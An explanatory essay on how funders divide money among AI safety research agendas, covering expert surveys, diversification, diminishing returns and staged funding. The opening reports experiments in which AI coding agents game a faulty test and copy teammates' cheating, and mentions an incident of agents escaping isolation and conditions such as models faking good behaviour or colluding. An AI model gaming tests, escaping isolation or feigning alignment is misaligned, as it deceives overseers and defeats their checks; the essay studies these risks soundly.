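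*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. In 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

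The experiments show that exposure can spread cheating, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

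The experts identified a subject that turned out to matter, but they gave no probabilities and predicted no events, so there is no forecast to score. Someone can think a subject is important and still not expect a particular event. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The five high ranks are also weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be. Six or seven people rated the importance of each area, and they were probably almost the same people each time. If they were enthusiastic about multi-agent research in general, that would have raised all five scores.

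Even a genuine success would be weak evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled panel would put the subject of the next major incident in its top third 60% of the time, while a random ranking would do so a third of the time. If the panel had seemed equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, a success should raise the probability of skill from 50% to 64%. The real update should be smaller, because anyone checking afterwards can choose which area an incident belongs to. The Hugging Face attack involved agents that escaped their isolation, so it also bears on environment isolation (ranked 23rd) and access control (44th). Research on communication between agents ranks 64th. The incident could count as a success or a failure, depending on which of these areas is chosen.

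A fair test would need many outcomes and rules, written in advance, for matching them to research areas. Even with 38 resolved questions, the tournament found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between its groups of experts and superforecasters. Accuracy on those questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so a good record on near-term events might not identify the best judges of AI safety agendas.

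### Why incidents are not payoffs

The return on funding a research agenda is the harm it prevents, compared with what would have happened without the money. A funder of multi-agent safety research therefore gains nothing when AI agents misbehave, whereas a stock's owner gains when its price rises. An incident can show that a problem is real, which supports a higher importance rating, but it provides almost no information about whether another $10 million would help solve it. It may also lower the value of further grants by attracting other funders to the same problem.

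Some of Vaid's other results are closer to practical benefit because they concern remedies. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. That record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, where the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A developer could use these findings to design safer teams of agents, for example by sending warnings before any work is accepted. The benefit would depend on whether developers adopt the idea, whether it works outside programming exercises, and whether they would have found it anyway.

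In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals that matches the survey's tractability question more closely. Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million, the sum the question specified. Applications closed in August, with awards due in the autumn, so the research has had no time to produce results. Significant progress by 2028 would fit the experts' prediction about tractability. To know how much of that progress the money caused, evaluators would also need to estimate what researchers would have achieved without it, in a field that the Hugging Face attack had already made more prominent.

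## Proposals to spread AI safety effort across agendas

Some AI safety researchers argue that funders should support a wider range of agendas because nobody knows which assumptions about future AI will turn out to be right, so the field should not rely on a single set of them. This argument does not depend on ratings like those in the expert survey. It supports funding a variety of agendas, but not necessarily in equal shares.

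### Covering the reasonable assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, sorts agendas by their assumptions. One assumption concerns how closely future AI will resemble today's systems. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to test current systems, while those who don't tend to work on theory or alternative designs. Other assumptions concern whether to define a safety goal explicitly or have the AI learn it from human feedback, and whether advanced AI will be one unified system or many separately trained parts. Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. One example is the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

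This implies some support for every reasonable set of assumptions, but no particular amount. Krakovna's suggestion of a lottery among good proposals doesn't imply equal shares for agendas either. If 100 good proposals are for the same amount and 80 of them are about testing models, model testing will receive about 80% of the money on average.

An investor diversifies to reduce variance, whereas Krakovna wants to make it more likely that at least some researchers are right. Even a funder who doesn't mind risk can share that aim. Suppose exactly one of two assumptions is true, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Each team has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem if its assumption is right, and no chance otherwise. The first team on the likelier assumption raises the probability of success by 35 percentage points, the second by 17.5 and the third by 8.75. The first team on the other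 assumption adds 15 points. A funder with two teams should therefore put both on the likelier assumption, but a third team should work on the other. The case for covering both assumptions gets stronger as the field grows, and with ten teams the best split is six and four.

Other advocates of spreading apply portfolio theory directly. They argue that as money for AI safety becomes plentiful, the main danger becomes missing good projects that funders' usual methods cannot recognize, rather than funding bad ones. They want funders to back uncorrelated projects, whose successes and failures have little to do with one another, and which differ in worldview and in what counts as evidence as well as in topic. Under their proposal, many different grantmakers would make small grants, review the results after 6 to 12 months and expand the projects that did unexpectedly well, so the shares would become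 unequal over time. Low correlation alone cannot justify a grant, since a project with no chance of working is uncorrelated with everything else.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* (2022) made a similar plea when the field was smaller. It criticized the approaches of newer groups, such as Redwood Research and Anthropic, for being correlated with one another, though they differed from MIRI's. It also acknowledged that searching existing paths more deeply might produce the winning approach.

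### When researchers converge

One reader responded to that concession in a comment on the post, writing that if researchers have converged on similar agendas because each finds them the most promising, it seems better for them to stay than to change direction for the sake of diversity. The reader cited John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who regards convergence as a good sign. Wentworth gave the example of himself, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who started from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem.

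This evidence is stronger when people reached their views independently. Suppose each researcher has a 70% chance of picking the better of two approaches. If three choose the same one independently, the probability that it is better rises from 50% to 93%. If two of them followed the first, it rises only to 70%.

*Intellectual diversity in AI safety* argues that newcomers have had to accept much the same reading before others take them seriously, which makes "correlated mistakes" more likely. Commenters disputed this account. One had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book, which is central to that reading. Another thought that many active researchers, perhaps most, agreed with only parts of it. The post gives no figures on how people came to their views, so there are only impressions of how independent those views are.

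Even independent agreement would not determine where the next person should work. In the example with two assumptions, everyone could agree that the first is more likely, and the third team should still work on the second. The objection is more convincing for individuals. A researcher who believes in an approach will probably do better work on it than on one a funder chose for variety. Funders can avoid this problem by supporting people who already favor the less popular approaches.

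### Where the money and people go now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
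| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the listed money in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because several figures are estimates and some money appears twice when funders give to one another. The table also counts all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of its money went to AI that year.

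Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and building organizations). The 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's, which counts everything from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a recruitment page for junior grantmakers, says the technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

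Coefficient Giving deliberately concentrates its money and expects to turn down even some good proposals to "prioritize our most important bets". Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. It also gave Redwood Research over $70 million for two years and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million for three years. If Coefficient Giving divided $1 billion equally among the 105 areas in the expert survey, each would get about $9.5 million. The grant to Resolution is about 17 times that, though a large organization can work in several areas. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spreads its money more thinly. Its Alignment Project has £27 million and announced 60 grants in its first round, which average at most £450,000.

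Large funders do not appear to have divided their money evenly among agendas. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset compiled by hand, records $763.6 million in individual grants from 2005 to mid-2026 and sorts events in the field into 18 directions. An equal split would have given each direction about $42 million. Field-building received $326.1 million, the evaluation of AI models $96.7 million, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, $1.04 million.

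These gaps depend heavily on how the dataset classifies grants. About $66 million of the evaluation money went to government bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU, but the dataset counts a similar British program as field-building. Moving the $66 million to field-building would cut the evaluation total from $97 million to $31 million. The interpretability figure excludes AI companies' spending on their own research and $50 million of venture capital for Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

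Company staff also dominate estimates of how many people work on each agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behavior by training on its outputs and is mainly done by company teams. It estimates that only 10 to 50 work full-time on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

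In a review of 34 areas and 77 organizations commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens found another imbalance, between research that produces recommendations and advocacy to get governments or companies to adopt them. Quick estimates put advocacy funding at less than 10% of research funding. Dickens also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three AI governance researchers for every governance advocate. These figures are rough, and Dickens did not seriously try to measure the overall split between research and advocacy. Still, all the available counts show that the field is far from equally divided.

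### How an equal split depends on the list

Suppose a funder's list has ten topics in AI evaluation and one in theory. An equal split gives theory 9% of the money. If the funder groups the ten evaluation topics under one heading, theory gets 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about either subject.

Actual lists of agendas differ at least as much. An equal split across the expert survey's 105 areas would give each just under 1% of the budget, and all of the money would go to technical work because the survey left out governance and policy. An equal split across Dickens's 34 areas would give each about 3%, with very little going to technical work, because Dickens focused on advocacy about AI risk and on making advanced AI go well for animals, and deliberately set technical research aside.

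Retirement savers face a similar problem. In 2001 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler compared pension plans with different menus of funds. Airline pilots whose plan offered five stock funds and one bond-like fund put 75% of their money in stocks. University of California employees, who could choose from one stock fund and four bond funds, put 34% in stocks. An equal split across the funds would have put 83% and 20% in stocks, so the savers' allocations only partly followed the mix of funds on offer.

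Pilots may like risk more than university employees do, so Benartzi and Thaler also ran an experiment in which university employees made hypothetical choices from different menus of funds. The employees put an average of 68% in stocks when four of the five funds held stocks, and 43% when only one did.

AI safety funders often decide which research areas to list when they invite proposals. Coefficient Giving drew up such a list with its advisers for a 2025 call for technical safety research, on which it planned to spend about $40 million. Researchers who want a grant have a reason to propose work in a listed area, so the list can influence the final split of funding before anyone scores a proposal.

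### Different labels, shared assumptions

A funder can make the split less sensitive to labels by treating agendas that would fail together as partly the same bet. Suppose agendas A, B and C are equally promising and equally risky. A and B have correlation ρ with each other, and neither is correlated with C. The minimum-variance formula then gives C a share of

(1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ)

C's share is 33% if the correlation between A and B (ρ) is 0, 43% if it is 0.5 and 50% if it is 1. In the last case, the formula correctly treats A and B as one agenda. But to use the formula, a funder must estimate ρ without a record of past returns.

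Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to judge from theory which techniques would fail together. They considered seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in development to fake good behavior.
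- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table shows how many of these conditions threaten each technique and how many also threaten reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots.

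| Technique | What it does | Conditions that threaten it | Shared with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Trains a model on human ratings | 5 | – |
| AI feedback | Trains a model on another AI's ratings | 6 | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 | 5 |
| Debate | Has two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, 1 unclear | 4 |
| Representation engineering | Changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty | 2 | 2 |
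| Iterated amplification | Has people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains on the results | 2 | 1 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not act | 1, 2 unclear | 0, 1 unclear |

An equal split among these techniques would be less diversified than it looks. The first three, whose weaknesses are almost identical, would get 43% of the money, and 86% would go to techniques that might fail if good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

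Dung and Mai calculate how much correlation between failures matters when a developer uses several safety techniques at once. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if the techniques always fail together.

A partly shared weakness is almost as bad. Suppose all ten techniques depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and other, independent causes bring each technique's total chance of failure to 10%. The chance that everything fails is 5.3% with two techniques and 5.0% with ten, and adding an eleventh that depends on the same assumption would barely change it. But adding a technique that doesn't depend on that assumption would cut the chance of total failure to about 1.5%, even if the technique failed independently 30% of the time. This supports Dung and Mai's advice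 that research should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones with familiar weaknesses.

Dung and Mai's table reflects their own judgment rather than measurements, and they call it exploratory. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely that is, so two techniques with the same entries may still fail at different times. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could add variety. Dung and Mai expect the cost of safety to be a serious obstacle to adoption for the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to bear that cost than competing companies.

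The assumption that future systems will resemble today's creates a similar dependence. If it is wrong, findings about how to train and test current language models may all lose value together, even if they came from different agendas. Krakovna points out that some value could remain, because lessons from tests on current systems can still apply to different ones. Iterative alignment, the largest agenda by staff in the part of Arb Research's review that gives these estimates, depends on other assumptions too. Arb lists about a dozen assumptions behind it, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice.

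### One donor and the whole field

Each investor depends on the returns on their own money, so each needs a diversified portfolio. Successful safety research would protect everyone, no matter who paid for it, so the division of the field's total funding is what matters. A donor who wants a balanced total should usually not split their own gift equally.

Suppose three agendas have $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and a donor has $5 million to give. An equal split raises the smallest agenda's share of the total from 10% to 11.1%, while giving everything to the smallest raises it to 14.3%. To even out the totals, a donor would fund the smallest agenda until it matches the next smallest, then fund both equally. With $26 million, the donor would give the third agenda $20 million to match the second, then give each of them $3 million more. Equalizing all three would take $80 million.

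Splitting a small gift equally can also leave each part too small to be useful. A donor who divided $50,000 among the survey's 105 areas would give each about $476.

Some funders already look for funding gaps. Manifund says the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give about $40 million in 2026, fills time-sensitive gaps. Dickens chose to study policy advocacy instead of technical research mainly because it gets less attention. But an agenda may have little money because it lacks capable people or workable ideas, so a gap doesn't prove that there is a good opportunity. Donors also have to count work that companies fund. Donors who wanted the same number of people on each agenda would give nothing to iterative alignment, because companies already have hundreds of staff working on it.

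Donors have trouble seeing where the funding gaps are, because funders publish their grants late or incompletely. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public database still did not include the $160 million grant to Resolution, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it had been finalizing in June. Donors who rely on the same outdated figures may also all fill the same gap. If five donors each give $10 million to an agenda that is $20 million short, without knowing about the others, they will overshoot by $30 million.

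A large funder can also undo a small donor's choice. If it wants an agenda to receive a certain total, it may give less after the small donor contributes and spend the difference on its next choice. The small donor has then increased funding for that next choice instead of for the agenda.

How Coefficient Giving divides its budget largely determines how the field's funding is divided. If it had put all of its 2025 money into one of ten agendas while every other listed funder split equally among all ten, that agenda would have received 75% of the total and each of the others less than 3%. Coefficient Giving says that most of its AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across possible dates for transformative AI, while one team plans specifically for it to arrive within a few years.

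Adding donors brings more variety only if they choose independently. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money depends on very few advisers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If many donors follow the same few advisers, they may all overlook the same agendas. Adding an adviser with different assumptions could therefore increase variety more than adding another donor.

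## A worked safety budget: what an equal split costs and what it saves

Portfolio tests score an allocation higher when its returns vary less, but a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk from AI has no reason to give up expected value for lower variance. Such a funder would choose a 20% chance of a 6-percentage-point reduction over a certain 1-point reduction, because the gamble's expected value is 1.2 points. The case for spreading money must therefore rest on something else, usually diminishing returns, where each further dollar put into an agenda achieves less than the one before.

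### Funders who ignore variance

Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that donors to large charities should give everything to the one with the highest expected value, because sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. On this view, splitting a gift lowers the expected good unless the charities are exactly tied.

This reasoning produces extreme results when applied to research grants. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, scored about 4,400 researchers on their publications and citations over five years, then searched for the funding rule that would have done best over the next five. They rated each rule by multiplying each researcher's share of the money by that researcher's later score and adding up the results, and the best lottery they found funded five people.

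They attribute this concentration to the heavy tails of scientific impact, in which a few papers receive a large share of the citations. But their scores are averages of percentile ranks between 0 and 1, so the best researcher counts for only about twice as much as a typical one. The concentration comes from the multiplication, which makes a researcher's last dollar worth as much as the first.

Spreading the money required adding a penalty for departing from equal chances. With the penalty, a researcher's chance of selection is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the score and a higher T means a heavier penalty. Someone who scores 1 is 1.6 times as likely to be selected as someone who scores 0.5 when T = 1, and 148 times as likely when T = 0.1. The funder has to choose T as a matter of policy, because fitting the rule to later results drove the penalty to zero.

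### Why returns to research diminish

Returns diminish even for a single problem if nobody knows how hard it is. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that yields nothing until total spending reaches some threshold, when it is solved completely. If the threshold could lie anywhere between x and y, with every doubling equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

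ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Suppose the threshold lies between $10 million and $10 billion. Each doubling of total spending then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra $1 million adds 0.14 points when total spending is $100 million, and 0.014 points when it is $1 billion.

In the essay *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole field. One example has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under what Cotton-Barratt calls naive selection, which is an equal split, every unsolved problem gets the same resources. The same assumptions give the results for two alternatives:

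| Resources spent | Solved, equal split | Solved, easiest first | Solved one at a time in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 49 | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 80 | about 38 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 94 | about 77 |

An equal split does much better than picking problems blindly, because the easy ones get solved early without anyone identifying them. But on the smallest budget, someone who can recognize the easy problems solves three times as many as the equal split does. The equal split wastes so much of that budget because money spent on a hard problem achieves nothing until the problem is solved.

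Returns also diminish because researchers duplicate one another's work, and a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* concludes that the returns to more researchers depend on how far they can divide the work into different useful tasks.

These arguments do not cover every kind of safety work. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of trash, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Running an established safety test on each new model may be similar. The same post notes that some problems may have no solution, in which case no amount of money helps.

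A small donor can also ignore diminishing returns, because a small gift barely changes what the next dollar achieves. The calculations below apply to a funder large enough to set the totals.

### Two agendas and one budget

The model below is illustrative and does not estimate any real agenda. An agenda that receives a share x of the budget reduces risk by a√x, so quadrupling its money doubles its risk reduction. The better agenda has a = 2, and the weaker one has a = 1.

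The best split makes the last dollar equally useful in both places. The extra benefit from a little more money is a/(2√x), and setting this equal for the two agendas gives shares proportional to a². With payoffs of 2 and 1, that is 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%:

| Split | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| 80% to the better agenda | 2.236 |
| Equal shares | 2.121 |
| Everything to the better agenda | 2.000 |
| 80% to the weaker agenda | 1.789 |
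| Everything to the weaker agenda | 1.000 |

The equal split loses 5% of the possible benefit. This is equivalent to losing 10% of the budget, because the best split could match the equal split with 10% less money. The equal split still does better than putting all the money into the agenda known to be better, because returns there diminish so much.

Now suppose the funder completely trusts a ranking that may be wrong. An 80/20 split gains 0.115 over equal shares when the ranking is right and loses 0.332 when it is wrong. The ranking must therefore be right at least 74% of the time for the 80/20 split to beat equal shares. This threshold varies little with how unequal the agendas are, from 75% when they are almost equally good to 71% when one is vastly better.

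It depends much more on how fast returns diminish. If an agenda pays ax^k, the square-root model is the case with k = 0.5, and a k of 1 means that returns do not diminish at all. Keeping the payoffs at 2 and 1 gives:

| k | Best share for the better agenda | Loss from an equal split | Accuracy needed by a funder who fully trusts the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 20% | 61% |
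| 0.75 | 94% | 12% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 2% | 75% |

With k = 1, any ranking that is right more than half the time justifies putting the whole budget into the top-ranked option. If returns are logarithmic, as in the model of unknown difficulty, the budget should be split in proportion to the payoffs, which here means two thirds and one third.

Tomasik roughly guesses that having $1 billion to give away would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as having $1 million, because good projects are hard to find. That corresponds to a k of at most 0.83 to 0.90, where an equal split loses 16 to 20%. But a billionaire can keep adding new projects, so returns within a single agenda probably diminish faster.

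### Using a ranking that is right 60% of the time

A funder who knows the ranking is unreliable can shrink the difference between the agendas before dividing the money. If the favorite is better with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, and the other agenda's is 2 − p. The best shares are proportional to the squares of these expected payoffs.

When p is 50%, the funder cannot tell the agendas apart and equal shares are optimal. Samuelson's argument for risk-averse investors applies again, with diminishing returns in place of risk aversion. When p is 60%, the expected payoffs are 1.6 and 1.4, so the best split is 57% and 43%. The funder then expects 2.126, only 0.2% more than from equal shares.

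For payoffs of a and b, the gain from using the ranking this way is

√(1 + d²) − 1, where d = (2p − 1)(a − b)/(a + b)

The gain depends on the square of d, so weak information adds very little. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the gain rises from 0.2% at 60% accuracy to 1.4% at 75% and 3.5% at 90%.

All of this assumes that the funder knows how accurate the ranking is. The next table shows what happens when the ranking is right 60% of the time but the funder assumes a different figure. The results are gains or losses compared with equal shares:

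| Accuracy the funder assumes | Favorite's share, payoffs 2 and 1 | Result | Favorite's share, payoffs 100 and 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 57% | +0.2% | 69% | +1.9% |
| 70% | 63% | 0.0% | 84% | +0.3% |
| 80% | 69% | −0.6% | 94% | −3.9% |
| 90% | 75% | −1.7% | 98.6% | −9.2% |
| 100% | 80% | −3.0% | 99.99% | −14.9% |

With payoffs of 100 and 1, a calibrated funder gains almost nine times as much from weak information, but an overconfident funder also loses more. In both cases, a funder who believes the ranking is right 70% of the time does about as well as one who splits the budget equally. So a funder can overestimate the ranking's edge over a coin toss by a factor of two before equal shares become the better choice.

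These gains also limit how much the funder should spend on ranking. A ranking that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.4% of the budget when the payoffs are 2 and 1, and 3.7% when they are 100 and 1. For comparison, science funders' overhead, as noted earlier, is about 4 to 7% of the money they distribute.

With two agendas, an equal split already gives half the money to the better one, so identifying it with 60% accuracy would improve the result by only 2%, even if it were infinitely more valuable than the other. But an equal split among ten agendas achieves only 34% of the best possible result if one is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each.

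With many agendas and square-root returns, the gain from calibrated estimates is approximately

√(1 + Rc²) − 1

Here c is the standard deviation of the agendas' true payoffs divided by their average, and R is the share of the variance in true payoffs that the estimates explain. With perfect estimates, R is 1.

| Spread of true payoffs (c) | Gain if R = 0.2 | Gain if R = 0.5 | Gain if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
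| 0.33 (half pay 2, half pay 1) | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| 2 | 34% | 73% | 124% |

If agendas differ as much as in the bottom row, estimates as noisy as the average of three NIH reviews could be well worth using. But R refers to payoffs, and expert scores may not track payoffs even when the experts agree.

### Minimum sizes and slow research

A square-root curve is steepest at the start, so on that curve the first dollar adds the most value. But many projects need a certain amount of money before they can do anything. Tomasik makes this point about start-up charities, where seed money determines whether the project starts.

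Suppose every agenda has a fixed cost m, and only the money above it produces results, with square-root returns. If the agendas look equally good and the funder divides a budget B equally among n of them, the total is

n√(B/n − m) = √(nB − n²m)

This is largest when n = B/(2m), so half of the money should cover fixed costs. With $100 million and a fixed cost of $5 million per agenda, the funder should support ten agendas at $10 million each. Splitting the money among twenty would cover only their fixed costs and achieve nothing, while splitting it among five would achieve 87% of the maximum, so funding too many agendas is riskier than funding too few.

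Other agendas cannot spend their full equal share. A group of six theorists might use only $3 million a year. If ten agendas split $100 million equally, $7 million of that group's share would go unspent. The funder should give the group $3 million and divide the remaining $97 million among the other nine agendas.

Theoretical work can also take many years of serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before. Some alignment researchers argue that this is typical of their field, because strong newcomers tend to start their own research programs instead of speeding up existing ones. If every program would succeed but take 30 years, funding more of them would not produce a solution sooner.

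Other researchers reply that most programs probably lead nowhere and nobody knows which ones, so funding more of them raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five programs and 65% with ten. But if none of the programs can finish before the funder's deadline, the money should go to work that could.

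### Agendas that could do harm

A research agenda can leave the world worse off than if nobody had funded it, whereas someone who buys a stock can lose no more than they put in. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. *What just happened?* argues from history that "pragmatic alignment" research helped the three leading AI companies push towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety.

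An equal split gives a harmful agenda the same share as any other. Suppose nine of ten agendas each produce a benefit of √x from funding x, while the tenth does h times as much harm as another agenda would do good with the same money. Compared with splitting the budget among the nine good agendas, an equal split among all ten loses 16% of the benefit if h is 1 and 37% if h is 3. Wrongly excluding a tenth agenda that is as good as the others loses only 5%.

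A funder who suspects an agenda is harmful but isn't sure has to weigh these two mistakes. If the agenda either does as much good as the others or does three times that much harm, its expected payoff is positive as long as the chance of harm is below 25%. But a funder who must give equal shares to everything on the list should exclude it once that chance exceeds 13%, because an agenda with a slightly positive expected payoff deserves a small grant, not a tenth of the budget.

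Harmful work is more likely to be funded when there are many independent funders. If ten funders assess a harmful agenda separately, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing their reasons for rejecting a proposal, but they then lose some of the independence that makes having many funders useful.

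### Starting equal and dropping the weaker half

A funder doesn't have to set the shares once and for all. Successive halving, an algorithm that Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013, begins with an equal split and concentrates the money as evidence arrives:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. Eight agendas need three rounds, because halving eight three times leaves one.
2. Split the first round's money equally among all the agendas.
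3. Compare the results and drop the weaker half.
4. Split the next round's money equally among those that remain, and repeat until one is left.

With eight agendas and $24 million, each round has $8 million to spend:

| Round | Agendas funded | Each receives | Total received so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | 4 | $2 million | $3 million |
| 3 | 2 | $4 million | $7 million |

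An ordinary equal split would give each agenda $3 million. Successive halving gives less than that to each agenda in the half it drops first and more than twice that to each of the two finalists.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used the method to choose training settings for machine-learning models. They typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than with standard methods.

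The benefit is smaller when the evidence is noisy and there are few options. Suppose one of the eight agendas is better than the other seven, which are equally good, and $1 million of work on an agenda measures its quality with a standard error equal to the best agenda's advantage. The best agenda then has an 18% chance of being eliminated at the first cut. If each cut uses only the latest round's results, successive halving identifies the best agenda 66% of the time, compared with 63% for an equal split. The larger gain is that the best agenda receives an average of $5.5 million instead of $3 million.

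With only two options, adaptive testing may not help to identify the better one. In *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved that, for tests with yes-or-no results and a fixed number of trials, no method can match equal sampling in every case and beat it in some. They judged methods by how fast the chance of error falls as trials accumulate. *Box Thirding* (2026) reports that an adaptive method that favors promising options makes significantly fewer mistakes than equal sampling, particularly when there are many options. These results concern only the final choice, but a funder also cares about what the money achieves before that choice is made.

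Staging takes time, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, shows how to weigh that cost with an example from the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. These are the expected costs in millions of dollars, first without and then with a charge of $1 million for each month until completion:

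| Plan | Development cost | Months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building prototypes one after another is cheapest if delay costs nothing, because the air force can stop as soon as it finds a good design. Building several at once is better if each month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million. A safety funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years also has much to lose from delay, and should start more agendas at the same time. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) adds that parallel work makes most sense when prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. By that reasoning, small trial grants suit agendas that can produce informative early results.

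A funder does not need many stages. In Scherer's calculations for approaches with a 1% chance of success, spreading the attempts over two years instead of one raised expected profits substantially, but a third or fourth year added little.

The number of agendas to start also depends on the funder's goal. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015) finds that a funder who wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start many and abandon most of them, while a funder who wants the highest expected total value should choose fewer projects at the outset and give them long-term grants. The two policies differ most when initial evaluations are very uncertain but soon improve. For AI safety, the two goals may largely coincide, since a few breakthroughs could account for most of the reduction in risk.

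Staged funding works only if early results help predict later ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing how quickly an option's results settle, nobody can rule out that a poor performer will end up best. Researchers can usually tell within hours whether a training run is improving. A theoretical agenda might have no results after the first year, so a funder who compares it with an agenda that tests existing models would probably drop it. Comparing slow agendas only with one another, on a longer schedule, would reduce this bias.

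The funder should also be willing to revive agendas after dropping them. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is and can pay to think of new approaches, all equally promising at first. The solver should work on a new approach until it has had as much effort as the old ones, then divide further effort equally among all of them before trying another. If the difficulty were known, it would be best to work on each approach for a fixed time and never return to it.

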